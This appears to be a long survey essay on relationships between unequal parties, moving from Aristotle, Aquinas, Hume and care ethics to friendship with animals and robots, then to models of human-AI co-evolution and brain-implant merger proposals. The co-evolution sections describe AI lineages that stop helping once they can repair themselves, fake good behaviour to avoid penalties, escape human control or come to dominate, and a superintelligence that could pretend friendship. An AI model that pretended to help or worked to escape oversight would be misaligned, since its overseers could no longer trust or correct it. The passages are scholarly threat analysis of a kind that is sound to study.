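Love in proportion to merit can make up for only some inequality. If one party far exceeds the other in virtue, wealth or anything else, Aristotle says, "they are no longer friends, and do not even expect to be so". His clearest example is the gods, who surpass humans in all good things, but he adds that ordinary people don't expect to be friends with kings or the wisest men either. He declines to set an exact limit. Friendship can survive a great deal of inequality, he says, but not a distance as great as that between a human and a god.

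Aristotle isn't entirely consistent about this, because he later compares people's friendship for the gods to children's friendship for their parents. The two passages may be compatible if the second describes only people's devotion to the gods, which doesn't require the gods to be their friends in return.

Aristotle says little about why great inequality should end a friendship. One clue is his remark that friendship is impossible where two parties have nothing in common, as with a craftsman and his tool, or a man and a horse or an ox. He says the same of a master and a slave considered as a slave. But he allows that the slave can be a friend when considered as a man, because there is some justice between any human and anyone who can share in a system of law or make an agreement. Unlike an ox, a god who was willing to make agreements and keep them would pass that test, so Aristotle must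 have had something more in mind, perhaps that friends need to share a way of life.

Aristotle also asks whether a man would wish his friend the greatest goods, since these include becoming a god, and the man would then lose the friend. Aristotle replies that a man wishes his friend well for the friend's own sake, so the friend has to remain the sort of being he is. On this view, the man wishes him the greatest goods that a human can have, though perhaps not all of them, since each man wishes good things most of all for himself.

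This reply works if becoming a god would replace the friend with somebody else, but it works less well for gradual change. If a man's old schoolfriend slowly becomes a great scientist and then a head of state, the two may find that they no longer have much to say to each other, even though the friend never became a different person. By wishing his friend well all along, the man would have helped to end the friendship.

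### Aquinas on friendship with God

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted much of Aristotle's account but rejected his conclusion about God. In *Of Charity, Considered In Itself* (*Summa Theologiae* II-II, question 23), he argues that charity, the Christian love of God, is a friendship. Its first article, *Is Charity Friendship?*, opens with objections based on Aristotle's claims. One is that friends live together, but God and the angels don't live among humans. Another is that friends love each other, but Christians are supposed to have charity towards their enemies.

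Aquinas agrees that wishing someone well isn't enough for friendship. The love must also be mutual and rest on what he calls *communicatio*, having or sharing something in common. He says it would be absurd to speak of friendship with wine or a horse. Humans do have something in common with God, because he shares his own happiness with them, and charity is the love based on this sharing. They share with God in the life of the mind, though not in bodily life, and they do so imperfectly now and fully in heaven. A person can also love enemies for God's sake, just as one can love a friend's badly behaved children for the friend's sake.

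Aquinas keeps Aristotle's requirement that friends have something in common, but thinks God can supply what he and humans share. According to the University of Notre Dame course notes *Treatise on Charity*, only God can begin the friendship, and he has to change humans for it to exist. Hütter (2016) quotes Aquinas's *On Charity*, which says people have charity only insofar as, "by sharing in grace, they become gods". Aristotle worried that a man would lose a friend who became a god, but for Aquinas, becoming something like a god allows a human to be God's friend.

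It is harder to see what the human does for God, because friends wish each other good and a perfect being already has every good. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* (2024) argues that mutuality, goodwill and sharing all exist in this friendship by analogy, in a form related to the human one but not identical to it. Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa* that charity makes people rejoice in the good God already has. Friends feel this way about each other's happiness, even when they did nothing to cause it. If Aquinas is right, friendship is possible across an infinite gap, but partnership isn't, because rejoicing isn't a contribution and humans have no power to contest God's decisions.

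His solution also depends on what the stronger party is sharing. God loses nothing by sharing his happiness, but a king who shared his land would have less of it, so he has a reason to keep the relationship on other terms.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Justice seems to require less than friendship, since people can deal justly with strangers they will never like. But Hume argued in his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* that a large enough gap in power rules out justice too.

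Hume thinks that people have a duty to follow rules about property and promises only because those rules are useful, so they have no such duty when the rules are useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would call anything "mine". If people cared about others as much as themselves, they wouldn't need promises. He also thinks that people starving in a besieged city may take whatever food they can find, because following the rules about property would no longer help them.

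Hume then imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist or make humans feel its resentment. People would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duties of justice toward them, and the creatures could own nothing. Hume writes, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Humans would never suffer for taking what they wanted, so rules against it would serve no purpose.

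Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans were so superior to American Indians that they were "tempted" to imagine themselves in the same position, and threw off justice and even humanity. That wording suggests the Europeans were wrong, but his theory makes it hard to say why. If their only mistake was to underestimate the Indians' strength, then the same treatment of a people who really couldn't resist would have been cruel but not unjust.

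Hume also has to explain who would find the rules useless. Property would be extremely useful to the weak creatures, who could then keep their food. He can disregard this only if those creatures don't belong to the public whose interests justify the rules. He excludes them on the ground that society "supposes a degree of equality", which is close to assuming what he set out to show.

Philosophers who base morality on agreement disagree about Hume's conclusion. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) largely accepts it. Gauthier treats moral rules as terms that rational people would accept because each of them gains, so animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside this kind of morality. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) borrows Hume's idea that questions of justice arise among people with roughly similar powers. But Rawls asks which principles people would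 choose if they didn't know whether they would be strong or weak, and he denies that their shares should reflect how much they could threaten one another. He thinks that anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of their own good is entitled to equal justice, and Hume's creatures might well qualify because they can reason.

Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) argues that Rawls combined two incompatible ideas, justice as a bargain that benefits everyone and justice as impartiality, and that he should have kept only the second. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) doesn't rely on a bargain. On his view, an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. If humans took the winter food of creatures too weak to fight back, the creatures could object that they would starve. That is an excellent reason to reject a principle that allows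 the taking, and the creatures' weakness doesn't diminish it.

Other critics deny that justice depends on any exchange. In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan defends "subject-centered" justice, which bases a being's claims on its needs and capacities rather than on what it can contribute or withhold. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues that social contract theories wrongly assume that the people who make the rules are the same as the people the rules are for. Someone who can't help write the rules may still have claims under them.

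These replies seem right about what the strong owe the weak, but Hume's description of the creatures' situation would still be accurate. The creatures could rightly make demands but could not enforce them. They would therefore lack standing and, like Pettit's slave with the kindly master, would still hold their possessions by permission.

Affection wouldn't necessarily make up for the weaker party's lack of power. Hume thinks that people who care enough about each other don't need justice. His example is marriage, where laws abolish divided property on the assumption that the couple's friendship is strong enough to do without it. Aristotle holds almost the opposite view, that the demands of justice grow with friendship, so cheating a comrade is worse than cheating a fellow citizen. Aristotle's view protects the weaker party better, because affection can fade.

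### People and animals who depend on others

Every society includes people who could never resist, bargain or return a favour. The philosopher Eva Kittay wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) partly from her experience with her daughter Sesha, who had severe cognitive disabilities. Kittay objects that Rawls pictures citizens as cooperating fully throughout their lives, which leaves out both dependents and their carers. A carer who puts a dependent person's needs first is in a poor position to bargain for herself, so others have to support her. Kittay calls this principle *doulia*, after the doula who cares for a new mother while the mother cares for her baby. Under this principle, what a carer receives in return needn't come from the person she cares for, whereas Aristotle expected the weaker friend to give something back to the stronger one.

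Kittay accepts that carers have more power than the people they care for, but holds that they dominate only when they use it illegitimately and against the dependent's interests. Pettit would say that a carer dominates if nobody could stop her from using her power this way, even if she never does. In her later book, *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay adds that care is complete only when the other person takes it up as care. A nurse who forces food on a patient who keeps spitting it out hasn't yet cared for him in this sense, however hard she has worked. The patient therefore has some influence over what counts as success.

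In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals, which humans bred to live in a shared society, are members of that society and should be its co-citizens. Wild animals should instead have something like sovereignty over their own territories. Animals such as pigeons and foxes, which live among people without belonging to their society, would have a status between the two.

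Citizens usually express their interests, follow shared rules and help to shape those rules. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that domesticated animals can do this through "dependent agency", an idea they take from work on people with cognitive disabilities. A dependent agent has preferences and can show them, but needs people who know it well to interpret and act on them. Suppose a flock of sheep keeps leaving one field for another. Someone who knows them might work out that they want shade, and a community that took them seriously would plant trees or move the fence. Humans could use the sheep's wool if this didn't exploit them, but couldn't kill them for meat. The sheep would have obligations too, such as learning not to injure others.

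Donaldson and Kymlicka don't want animals to be mere wards, and the sheep they describe have more than wards usually get, since they contribute to the community and their preferences can change what it does. But if the person interpreting those preferences is lazy, or thinks the sheep want whatever is cheapest for the farmer, the sheep can't dismiss her or appeal her decision. Other humans would have to do that for them. The dependents Kittay writes about are often in the same position. Sesha could show pleasure or distress, but she relied on others to make a complaint.

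Both accounts therefore describe very good guardianship with some elements of partnership. They give the weaker party more say than standing. Courts, inspectors and rival advocates would make the guardianship safer because a bad guardian would have to answer to them, but in both accounts they come from the stronger group.

### Friendship with animals

Fröding and Peterson (2011), in *Animal Ethics Based on Friendship*, argue that humans and some animals can have what Aristotle called friendships of utility, provided that both sides benefit and the benefit arises from their capacity to communicate and interact. If Aristotle was wrong to exclude animals, friendship might be possible between more unequal parties than he allowed.

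Joe and his dog Buster meet both conditions. Joe gives Buster food and exercise, Buster keeps burglars away and relieves Joe's boredom, and they can communicate a few simple things to each other. Mary, a farmer, has a weaker friendship with Rose, one of her many cows. A hunter has no friendship with a moose he has never met. Fröding and Peterson conclude that eating beef is morally worse than eating hunted moose, because farmers are, or ought to be, friends with their cattle.

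Many species live in lasting groups or pairs and pass information to each other, contrary to Aristotle's claim that animals come together only to reproduce, whereas humans share "the various purposes of life". A dolphin named Akeakamai even learned a gesture language in which word order changed the meaning, so she could distinguish an instruction to take a person to a surfboard from one to take the surfboard to the person.

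This shows that Aristotle underestimated animals' social lives. It's a weaker objection to his other reason for excluding the ox, that humans share no law or agreements with it. Buster can obey Joe and ask for food, but the two can't agree on terms.

Mutual benefit also seems too weak a basis for friendship. Fröding and Peterson think Mary must give Rose a good life and not kill her prematurely, but their argument doesn't rule out killing her eventually. Most people would doubt that someone who planned to kill Rose was her friend. *Friendship and Animals* (2011), a reply in the same journal, calls mutual benefit an untenable basis for friendship between humans and other animals, though it doesn't reject such friendship altogether.

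### Friendship with machines

John Danaher's *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) argues that robots can plausibly be friends, even of the highest, virtuous kind. He first made the case in an essay on the website of IEET, an institute for technology ethics. In it, he describes how American soldiers in Iraq gave a military funeral, with a 21-gun salute, to a bomb-disposal robot they called Boomer.

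In the essay, Danaher lists four conditions that philosophers often set for such friendship:

- The friends share values and interests.
- They present themselves to each other honestly.
- They regard each other as equals.
- They spend time together in many different circumstances.

Critics say that robots fail all four conditions, because they have no inner life, pretend to care, are too unlike humans to be their equals and can do only a few things. Danaher replies that robots may meet the conditions one day and, more controversially, that they need only behave as if they did. He argues that people can't observe their human friends' inner lives either, so they judge them entirely by how they act. He sees no reason to ask more of a robot whose behaviour is as good as a human friend's.

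This reply is weak because people treat behaviour as evidence of something else. Suppose a man dies believing a colleague was his closest friend, when the colleague had acted the part perfectly for thirty years to inherit his house. The man never had reason to doubt his colleague, but most people would say he was deceived, not that he had a friend. Danaher seems to recognise this problem, since he says that learning of a lie is worse in a virtuous friendship than between tennis partners.

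The philosopher Alexis Elder worries about patients in care who mistake machines for friends. Elder (2016) recommends designs unlikely to fool anyone, such as Paro, a robot seal, since few people meet seals in ordinary life. A realistic robot baby would be riskier. In a doctoral thesis, Hornsby similarly distinguishes deluded users, who believe that a robot is their friend, from users who only imagine it as part of a game.

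Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, ask instead whether a human can be a friend to an AI. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake. Lott and Hasselberger argue that today's chatbots have no good of their own, unlike a dog, which can live well or badly whatever anyone else wants from it. A user therefore can't care about a chatbot's good as a friend would. This also counts against one-sided robot friendship. They report that Nancy Jecker accepts that robots don't like people back, but thinks people can still have "e-friendships" with them through one-way affection.

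If Lott and Hasselberger are right, friendship requires more than partnership, which seems to require only that the AI have aims it can defend. Their argument covers current systems built on language models and might not apply to an AI with real needs. Helen Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* argues that friendship comes in degrees, so humans could in theory already have some degree of friendship with social robots.

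Danaher also points out that a machine could improve friendships between unequal humans. An old man who depends on his daughter to wash and dress him may find it hard to feel like her equal. If a robot did some of that work, the two of them might get on better as friends.

Nearly everyone in this debate asks whether the machine is good enough to be a human's friend. Aristotle asked the reverse about the gods, whether humans are too far beneath them to be their friends. Jorion, in *AIs and humans*, is an exception. He thinks that human survival among superintelligences will depend on whether they feel *philia* for people, and he hopes for an unbalanced but genuine friendship. Some of the usual objections don't apply to a superintelligence befriending humans, because humans plainly have a good of their own that it could care about. But it would still have to want to, and if the distance were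 great enough, Aristotle would doubt that the result was friendship. Danaher's reply about behaviour would not reassure humans much, because a far cleverer being could presumably pretend to be a friend for as long as it liked.

### What each side has to do

The accounts ask different things of the stronger and the weaker party:

| Account | What the stronger party must do | What the weaker party must do |
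|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Be better in character as well as more powerful, help the weaker, and not be too far above them | Love more than it is loved, give honour and repay what it can |
| Aquinas | Begin the friendship and share its own happiness | Return the love and let itself be changed |
| Hume | Be gentle, and be just only to those who can resist | Be able to make its resentment felt, if it wants justice |
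| Gauthier | Keep to terms from which both sides gain | Have something to offer |
| Scanlon | Follow principles that the weaker couldn't reasonably reject | Have reasons of its own, but no particular strength |
| Kittay | Give care that the dependent can accept, and support the carers | Take up the care, as far as it can |
| Donaldson and Kymlicka | Learn what the weaker want and change shared rules to suit | Show its preferences and follow basic social rules |
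| Fröding and Peterson | Benefit the weaker and respond to its signals | Benefit the stronger and communicate with it |
| Danaher | Behave consistently as a friend would | The same |

For Hume and Gauthier, the weaker party can secure justice only by becoming stronger or more useful. The other accounts mostly allow it to stay weak, but then it has to rely on the stronger party to keep to the terms, or on someone else with enough power to enforce them.

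## Co-evolution of humans and AI

Many species have depended on each other for millions of years without friendship, justice or anyone to enforce an agreement. They keep helping because individuals that help their partner species leave more descendants. AI systems could evolve in a similar way. Developers copy some models, alter them and retire others, so whatever behaviour gets a model copied becomes more common. If being useful to humans gets models copied, evolution might keep AI helpful even when humans could no longer insist on it.

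### How mutualisms last and how they end

Biologists measure what each species gains from a mutualism by its fitness, which is roughly its number of surviving offspring. Cheating is a constant threat because a partner that takes the benefit and gives nothing back keeps the resources it would have used to help, so its descendants should spread unless something stops them.

Partner choice is one thing that stops partners from cheating each other. Small cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer to eat the mucus that protects the larger fish's skin. A large fish that gets bitten often goes to another cleaner.

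Sanctions work even when neither side leaves. Soybean plants house bacteria in lumps on their roots and feed them in return for nitrogen. In an experiment reported in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some of these lumps with air containing almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria had none to supply. The plants reduced the oxygen reaching those lumps, and the bacteria there multiplied about half as much.

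Shared reproduction can also align partners' interests. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from plant sap, and mothers pass the bacteria directly to their young, so a strain that starved its aphid would die with it. When Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox made algae spread between unrelated jellyfish, rather than from parent to offspring, the algae evolved to multiply faster at the jellyfish's expense.

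As Mohseni points out, partner choice and sanctions both need leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs. Mutualisms therefore often break down when one side stops needing the other. In one field experiment, researchers fertilised some plots for 22 years, which gave the clover another source of nitrogen. Root bacteria from those plots then helped clover less than bacteria from unfertilised plots did.

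### Mitochondria and the cell that lost them

Animal, plant and fungal cells get most of their usable energy from mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved into another cell well over a billion years ago. Those bacteria probably had thousands of genes, most of which have since moved to the host cell's nucleus or disappeared. A human mitochondrion keeps 37 genes, which code for only 13 proteins. Genes in the nucleus code for the thousand or so other proteins it uses.

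Mitochondria can't live alone, and the host largely controls their number. Even so, the interests of mitochondria and host conflict in some ways. Most plants pass on mitochondria through their seeds but not their pollen, so mitochondrial genes that disable pollen can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. In many species, genes in the nucleus have evolved that restore the pollen.

The partnership between cells and their mitochondria is one of the longest in nature, but it has ended at least once. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria at all, although its ancestors did. It lives almost without oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. Related organisms in similar places still have shrunken mitochondria, apparently because these assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that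 the cell needs. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes from bacteria that let the rest of the cell do this job, so they could then lose their mitochondria.

Such losses seem to be very rare, which is some comfort to anyone who hopes AI will keep depending on humans. But this substitute evolved by chance, whereas engineers and AI systems can look for substitutes on purpose.

### Domestication

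In domestication, one partner gains substantial influence over the other's care and breeding. The world has more than a billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Measured by reproductive success, as biologists measure it, cattle have gained enormously from humans. So have chickens, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, though farmers kill most of those bred for meat at about six weeks old. Breeders have made commercial turkeys so heavy that they can't mate naturally, so workers inseminate them. A relationship can therefore be mutualistic in the biological sense even when hardly anyone would choose the life one partner leads.

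Whoever controls another group's breeding can change what that group wants. In Siberia in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes from fur farms. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups whined for human attention and licked their handlers. If humans lived contentedly under an AI that had shaped their upbringing for generations, their contentment would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

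At present AI is the domesticated partner, because humans decide which models to copy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, call this a "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that they consider AI less likely to cause a catastrophe while humans keep a breeder's control, though it could escape that control. AI could also evolve faster than animals do, because it might work out what it needs to survive and copy the code from elsewhere, much as bacteria can pick up antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

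### Helpfulness as insurance

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a mathematical model in their November preprint, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They point out that dependence isn't enough. If helpful AI makes humans richer and humans then support all AI, unhelpful AI gets the same support without giving anything in return. Helpfulness can spread only if helpful AI gets something that unhelpful AI doesn't.

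Lo and Zhao suggest that AI copies could benefit from helping humans if humans rescue them in return. Copies of an AI model share code, data and hardware, so one fault or power shortage can affect them all at once. If humans then restore mainly the copies that helped them, helping humans acts as insurance against such failures.

The model follows lineages, which are families of AI copies with the same tendencies, through repeated cycles of training and deployment. In each cycle a copy either helps humans or spends everything it has on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour alignment, but they mean only what the AI does, whatever its aims. The model uses these quantities:

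- p is the probability that a shared failure, or shock, occurs in a given cycle.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of the resources a copy could otherwise spend on making more copies.
- s is the accuracy of human targeting. After a shock, humans restore a copy that helped them with probability s and one that didn't with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if humans restore copies at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
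- hH is human repair capacity, the number of copies that a restored copy contributes to the next cycle because of human help.
- hA is self-repair capacity, the number it contributes without human help.

Suppose p is 0.02, c is 0.1, humans never make a mistake, and the AI can't repair itself. The table compares lineages that start at the same size and go through 100 cycles, two of which bring a shock.

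| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle, relative to never helping | Share of copies restored after a shock | Final size, relative to the 20% lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 99.5% | 5% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.006 |

A mixture of helping and not helping does best in the long run. The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock destroys it, while the one that always helps loses nothing in a shock but gives up a tenth of its growth in each of the other 98 cycles.

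If humans offer no reward except rescue, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

The result can't go below 0 or above 1, and the formula requires s to be above one half. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for human help that goes to copies that didn't earn it, and the third for the AI's ability to repair itself. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, the first term is 0.2, and the formula gives these shares:

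| Accuracy of human targeting, s | Self-repair relative to human capacity, hA/hH | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

If the AI cannot repair itself, humans have to be right more than about 86 per cent of the time for any of its helpfulness to survive. Even if humans are never wrong, its helpfulness disappears once it can repair itself about 20 per cent as well as they can.

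Rescue alone cannot support a share above p/c. If engineers made AI more reliable, so that shocks came once in 1,000 cycles rather than once in 50, the largest share that selection could favour would fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Rewards in normal times avoid this limit. If humans never misdirect a reward and it at least offsets the loss from helping, selection favours helping all the time.

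The result also depends on copies in a lineage choosing independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. If they all act alike in each cycle, the lineage can't mix the two behaviours, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. With the same p and c and perfect targeting, it favours never helping once self-repair exceeds only about 0.6 per cent of human capacity.

### How the insurance could fail

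In the model, growth and competition tend to weaken AI's dependence on humans. An AI lineage can put resources into repairing itself, and once this protects it more than helping humans does, selection eliminates helping. Population growth can also weaken dependence, even if self-repair technology never improves, because a fixed amount of human repair is divided among more copies and each copy gets less.

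Humans may also stop directing their help to the AI systems that have been helpful. Checking which systems were helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from the good behaviour it encourages. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are fully shared, people who check do worse than people who leave it to others, and checking dies out. If those who check keep enough of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. When too few people check, the AI isn't helpful enough to make checking worth the effort.

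Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, which seems an odd way to describe software audits. But the problem doesn't depend on inheritance, because a company that pays to inspect its AI suppliers could lose business to one that doesn't. A government could solve this by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions.

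Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep humans alive. In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster, and all other AI activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If AI activity eventually outweighed everything else that affects human numbers, and 20 per cent of it were helpful, each unit of helpful activity would have to do more than four times as much good as each unit of other activity did harm. Otherwise the human population would shrink, and if the AI could outgrow humans without their help, humans would eventually die out.

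Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, all with no self-repair. The favoured share was large enough for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of these combinations, rising to 36.4 per cent when humans also gave a reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal resources. They warn that these figures aren't probabilities of what will happen.

The conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that AI activity harms humans whenever it doesn't help them. An AI that copied itself on a distant moon might neither help nor harm them. The assumption is more plausible on Earth, because data centres and people compete for land and energy.

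If an AI depends completely on humans for repair, humans have some protection even when it isn't helpful enough. When human numbers fall, humans can restore less of the AI after each shock, so it shrinks and humans recover. This happened repeatedly in one simulation. If the AI can do much of its own repair, the outcome can depend on the chance timing of shocks. The AI became helpful enough within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that differed only in this timing. Early shocks helped humans by slowing the AI's growth.

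Humans can also control AI directly by restricting systems they judge unhelpful. In one example, inspectors are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources, while pretending to help uses 15 per cent and escaping control uses 20 per cent. Helpful AI does best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a punished AI's copies. A weaker penalty doesn't make helping worthwhile. A stronger one makes pretending a better strategy than helping, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful AI by mistake.

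### A more hopeful model

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, April 2026) argues that mutualism can last if institutions govern it well. In its model, humans supply AI with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI supplies prediction, planning and physical help. Governance, which includes monitoring, law and the ability to undo decisions, limits conflict.

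Chakraborty simulated how human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict affect one another. From his standard starting point, human well-being and AI development both reach a high level and stay there. Without governance, AI comes to dominate. Too much governance also gives a poor result because it holds back AI development and its benefits. Lo and Zhao's penalties fail instead because they encourage AI to fake good behaviour.

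He then tried 1,225 combinations of initial levels of governance and AI development. Of these, 52.5 per cent ended in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in domination by AI and 7 per cent in a lasting state with little benefit. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination. The 52.5 per cent isn't comparable with Lo and Zhao's much lower 2.4 per cent, because each figure depends on the ranges chosen for the study.

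Four assumptions explain most of the difference in outlook:

| | Chakraborty | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| AI's need for humans | Stays fixed as AI develops | Can fall as AI learns to repair itself |
| AI's growth | Slows by itself | Can continue without limit |
| Oversight by humans | Costs the people who provide it nothing | Costs them something, so others can leave it to them |
| Competition between AI variants | None | Unhelpful variants can replace helpful ones |

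The first and last assumptions seem the hardest to defend, because developers are trying to make AI more independent and are competing with each other. Mohseni, who also considers competing variants, concludes that AI stays aligned only while misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss. Chakraborty's assumption about oversight is more reasonable if governments pay for the oversight.

Chakraborty also proves that, under certain conditions, his system always settles into a single stable "coexistence equilibrium". He defines such an equilibrium as any state in which the quantities stop changing, so humans could be doing badly in it.

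### Humans and AI as one organism

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to a major evolutionary transition, in which separate entities become parts of a new evolutionary individual. An evolutionary individual is a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. In past transitions, bacteria became mitochondria inside another organism, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies whose workers mostly don't breed.

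Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines people whose AI devices affect how many children they have. When a child is born, the algorithms on the parents' devices are copied to the child's device. Children would then inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes, and selection could favour some combinations over others. Social customs could establish this inheritance without any change to human biology or any connection to the brain.

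Unlike mitochondria, whose ancestors lived independently, AI would enter a transition in individuality as something humans made. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers cases in which one part of the future individual begins as a product or tool of the other.

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, held a working group in September 2026 on symbiogenesis, the process in which organisms combine to form new kinds of life. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes the group as an attempt to apply this idea to humans and machines. James Evans and Benjamin Bratton organised it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google, which paid part of the cost. Evans called the approach promising, and the group plans a position paper. So far it has offered a way of looking at AI, but no evidence that humans and machines are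 merging.

Müller and colleagues also discuss a major transition, but they focus mainly on AI evolving in its own right. Humans could then be its breeders, or just part of the environment it adapts to.

### What would count as evidence

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists social influence, feedback loops and growing dependence on AI as early signs of an evolutionary transition. These signs are weak, because dependence is common without such a transition. Billions of people would starve without wheat, rice and maize, but people and their crops are still separate organisms.

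The same institute sets a stricter test in *When does a tool become part of an individual?*. Combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation in ways that let selection act on the combination. A researcher could look for several things:

- Families would use AI systems that differed in lasting ways.
- Children's systems would resemble their parents' more than those of strangers.
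- Some combinations would leave more descendants because of how the person and the AI worked together, and not only because the family was rich.
- An AI lineage would usually disappear if the family it served died out.

Little of this seems true today. Millions of unrelated people use the same few models and can switch whenever they like. Companies copy a model because it sells, whether or not its users have children. In this respect AI is more like the algae that spread between unrelated jellyfish than the bacteria that aphids inherit. Selection on families would also be slow. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 cycles in one human generation, so a model might change beyond recognition before any child inherited it.

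Businesses might pass the test sooner than families. A company that combined people and AI could open branches that copied its software and working methods, and the more successful arrangements could spread within years. But its staff could still leave, so its parts would be much less tightly bound together than those of a cell.

The transition might even have happened long ago, if biologists define it loosely enough. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) describes a proposal that human bands and their distinct cultures formed a kind of organism at least half a million years ago. Anyone who accepts that should probably find a union of humans and AI less alarming, since people have evidently kept minds of their own.

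### What would happen to individual people

heise online's *Research* reports Hochberg's view that such a transition would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening". He says that past transitions often cost the parts their autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is true, but the stability belongs mainly to the whole. A human body sheds skin cells constantly and makes some of its cells kill themselves when they are damaged. Most worker ants never reproduce. If a union of humans and AI evolved in the same way, it could thrive while using up the people in it.

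Unlike cells, people can suffer and object. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a single mind and asks what else it would need to become one. Humans who were part of such an individual could therefore keep separate thoughts and wishes even if selection acted on the whole. Their interests would matter as much as before, but evolution would protect those interests only where doing so helped the whole reproduce.

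The loss of autonomy might also be unequal. When mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus, control over the partnership moved with them. If people handed their knowledge and skills to AI and could no longer live without it, they would be in much the same position as the mitochondria. AI would likewise be in that position if humans kept control of how it was built and copied. In either case, the controlled side would lack the say in shared goals and the power to refuse that a partnership requires.

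## Joining human and machine into one mind

Evolution would need many generations to bind humans and AI together. Some technologists hope to join them much sooner, by connecting AI to the brain or making it part of how people think. If they succeeded, people would have AI's abilities themselves, which would close the capability gap between humans and AI.

### Musk's and Altman's proposals

Elon Musk called AI humankind's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. His answer, according to the website gotcha!, is a "symbiosis with machines". In 2016 he founded Neuralink to develop implants that connect the brain to a computer. The company's trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech problems, but IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* quotes his prediction that implants will eventually do more than treat disabilities, "augmenting intelligence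 and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman calls a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and machines should form one team whose members care about each other. The merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He guesses that if people don't merge successfully, they will be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, comparable to the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

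Belonging to one species has never united humans, so merging with machines wouldn't by itself prevent conflict. Altman also thinks the merger has already begun, citing phones that direct what people do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. He admits he finds both very hard to resist. People in these examples have grown closer to machines by losing some control over their own lives, so the examples are a poor argument for merging further.

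### What the implants can do

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, the company says people with the implant have moved a cursor, played chess and used design software by thought. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which summarises the company's reports, adds that one man fed himself with a robotic arm. Some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters.

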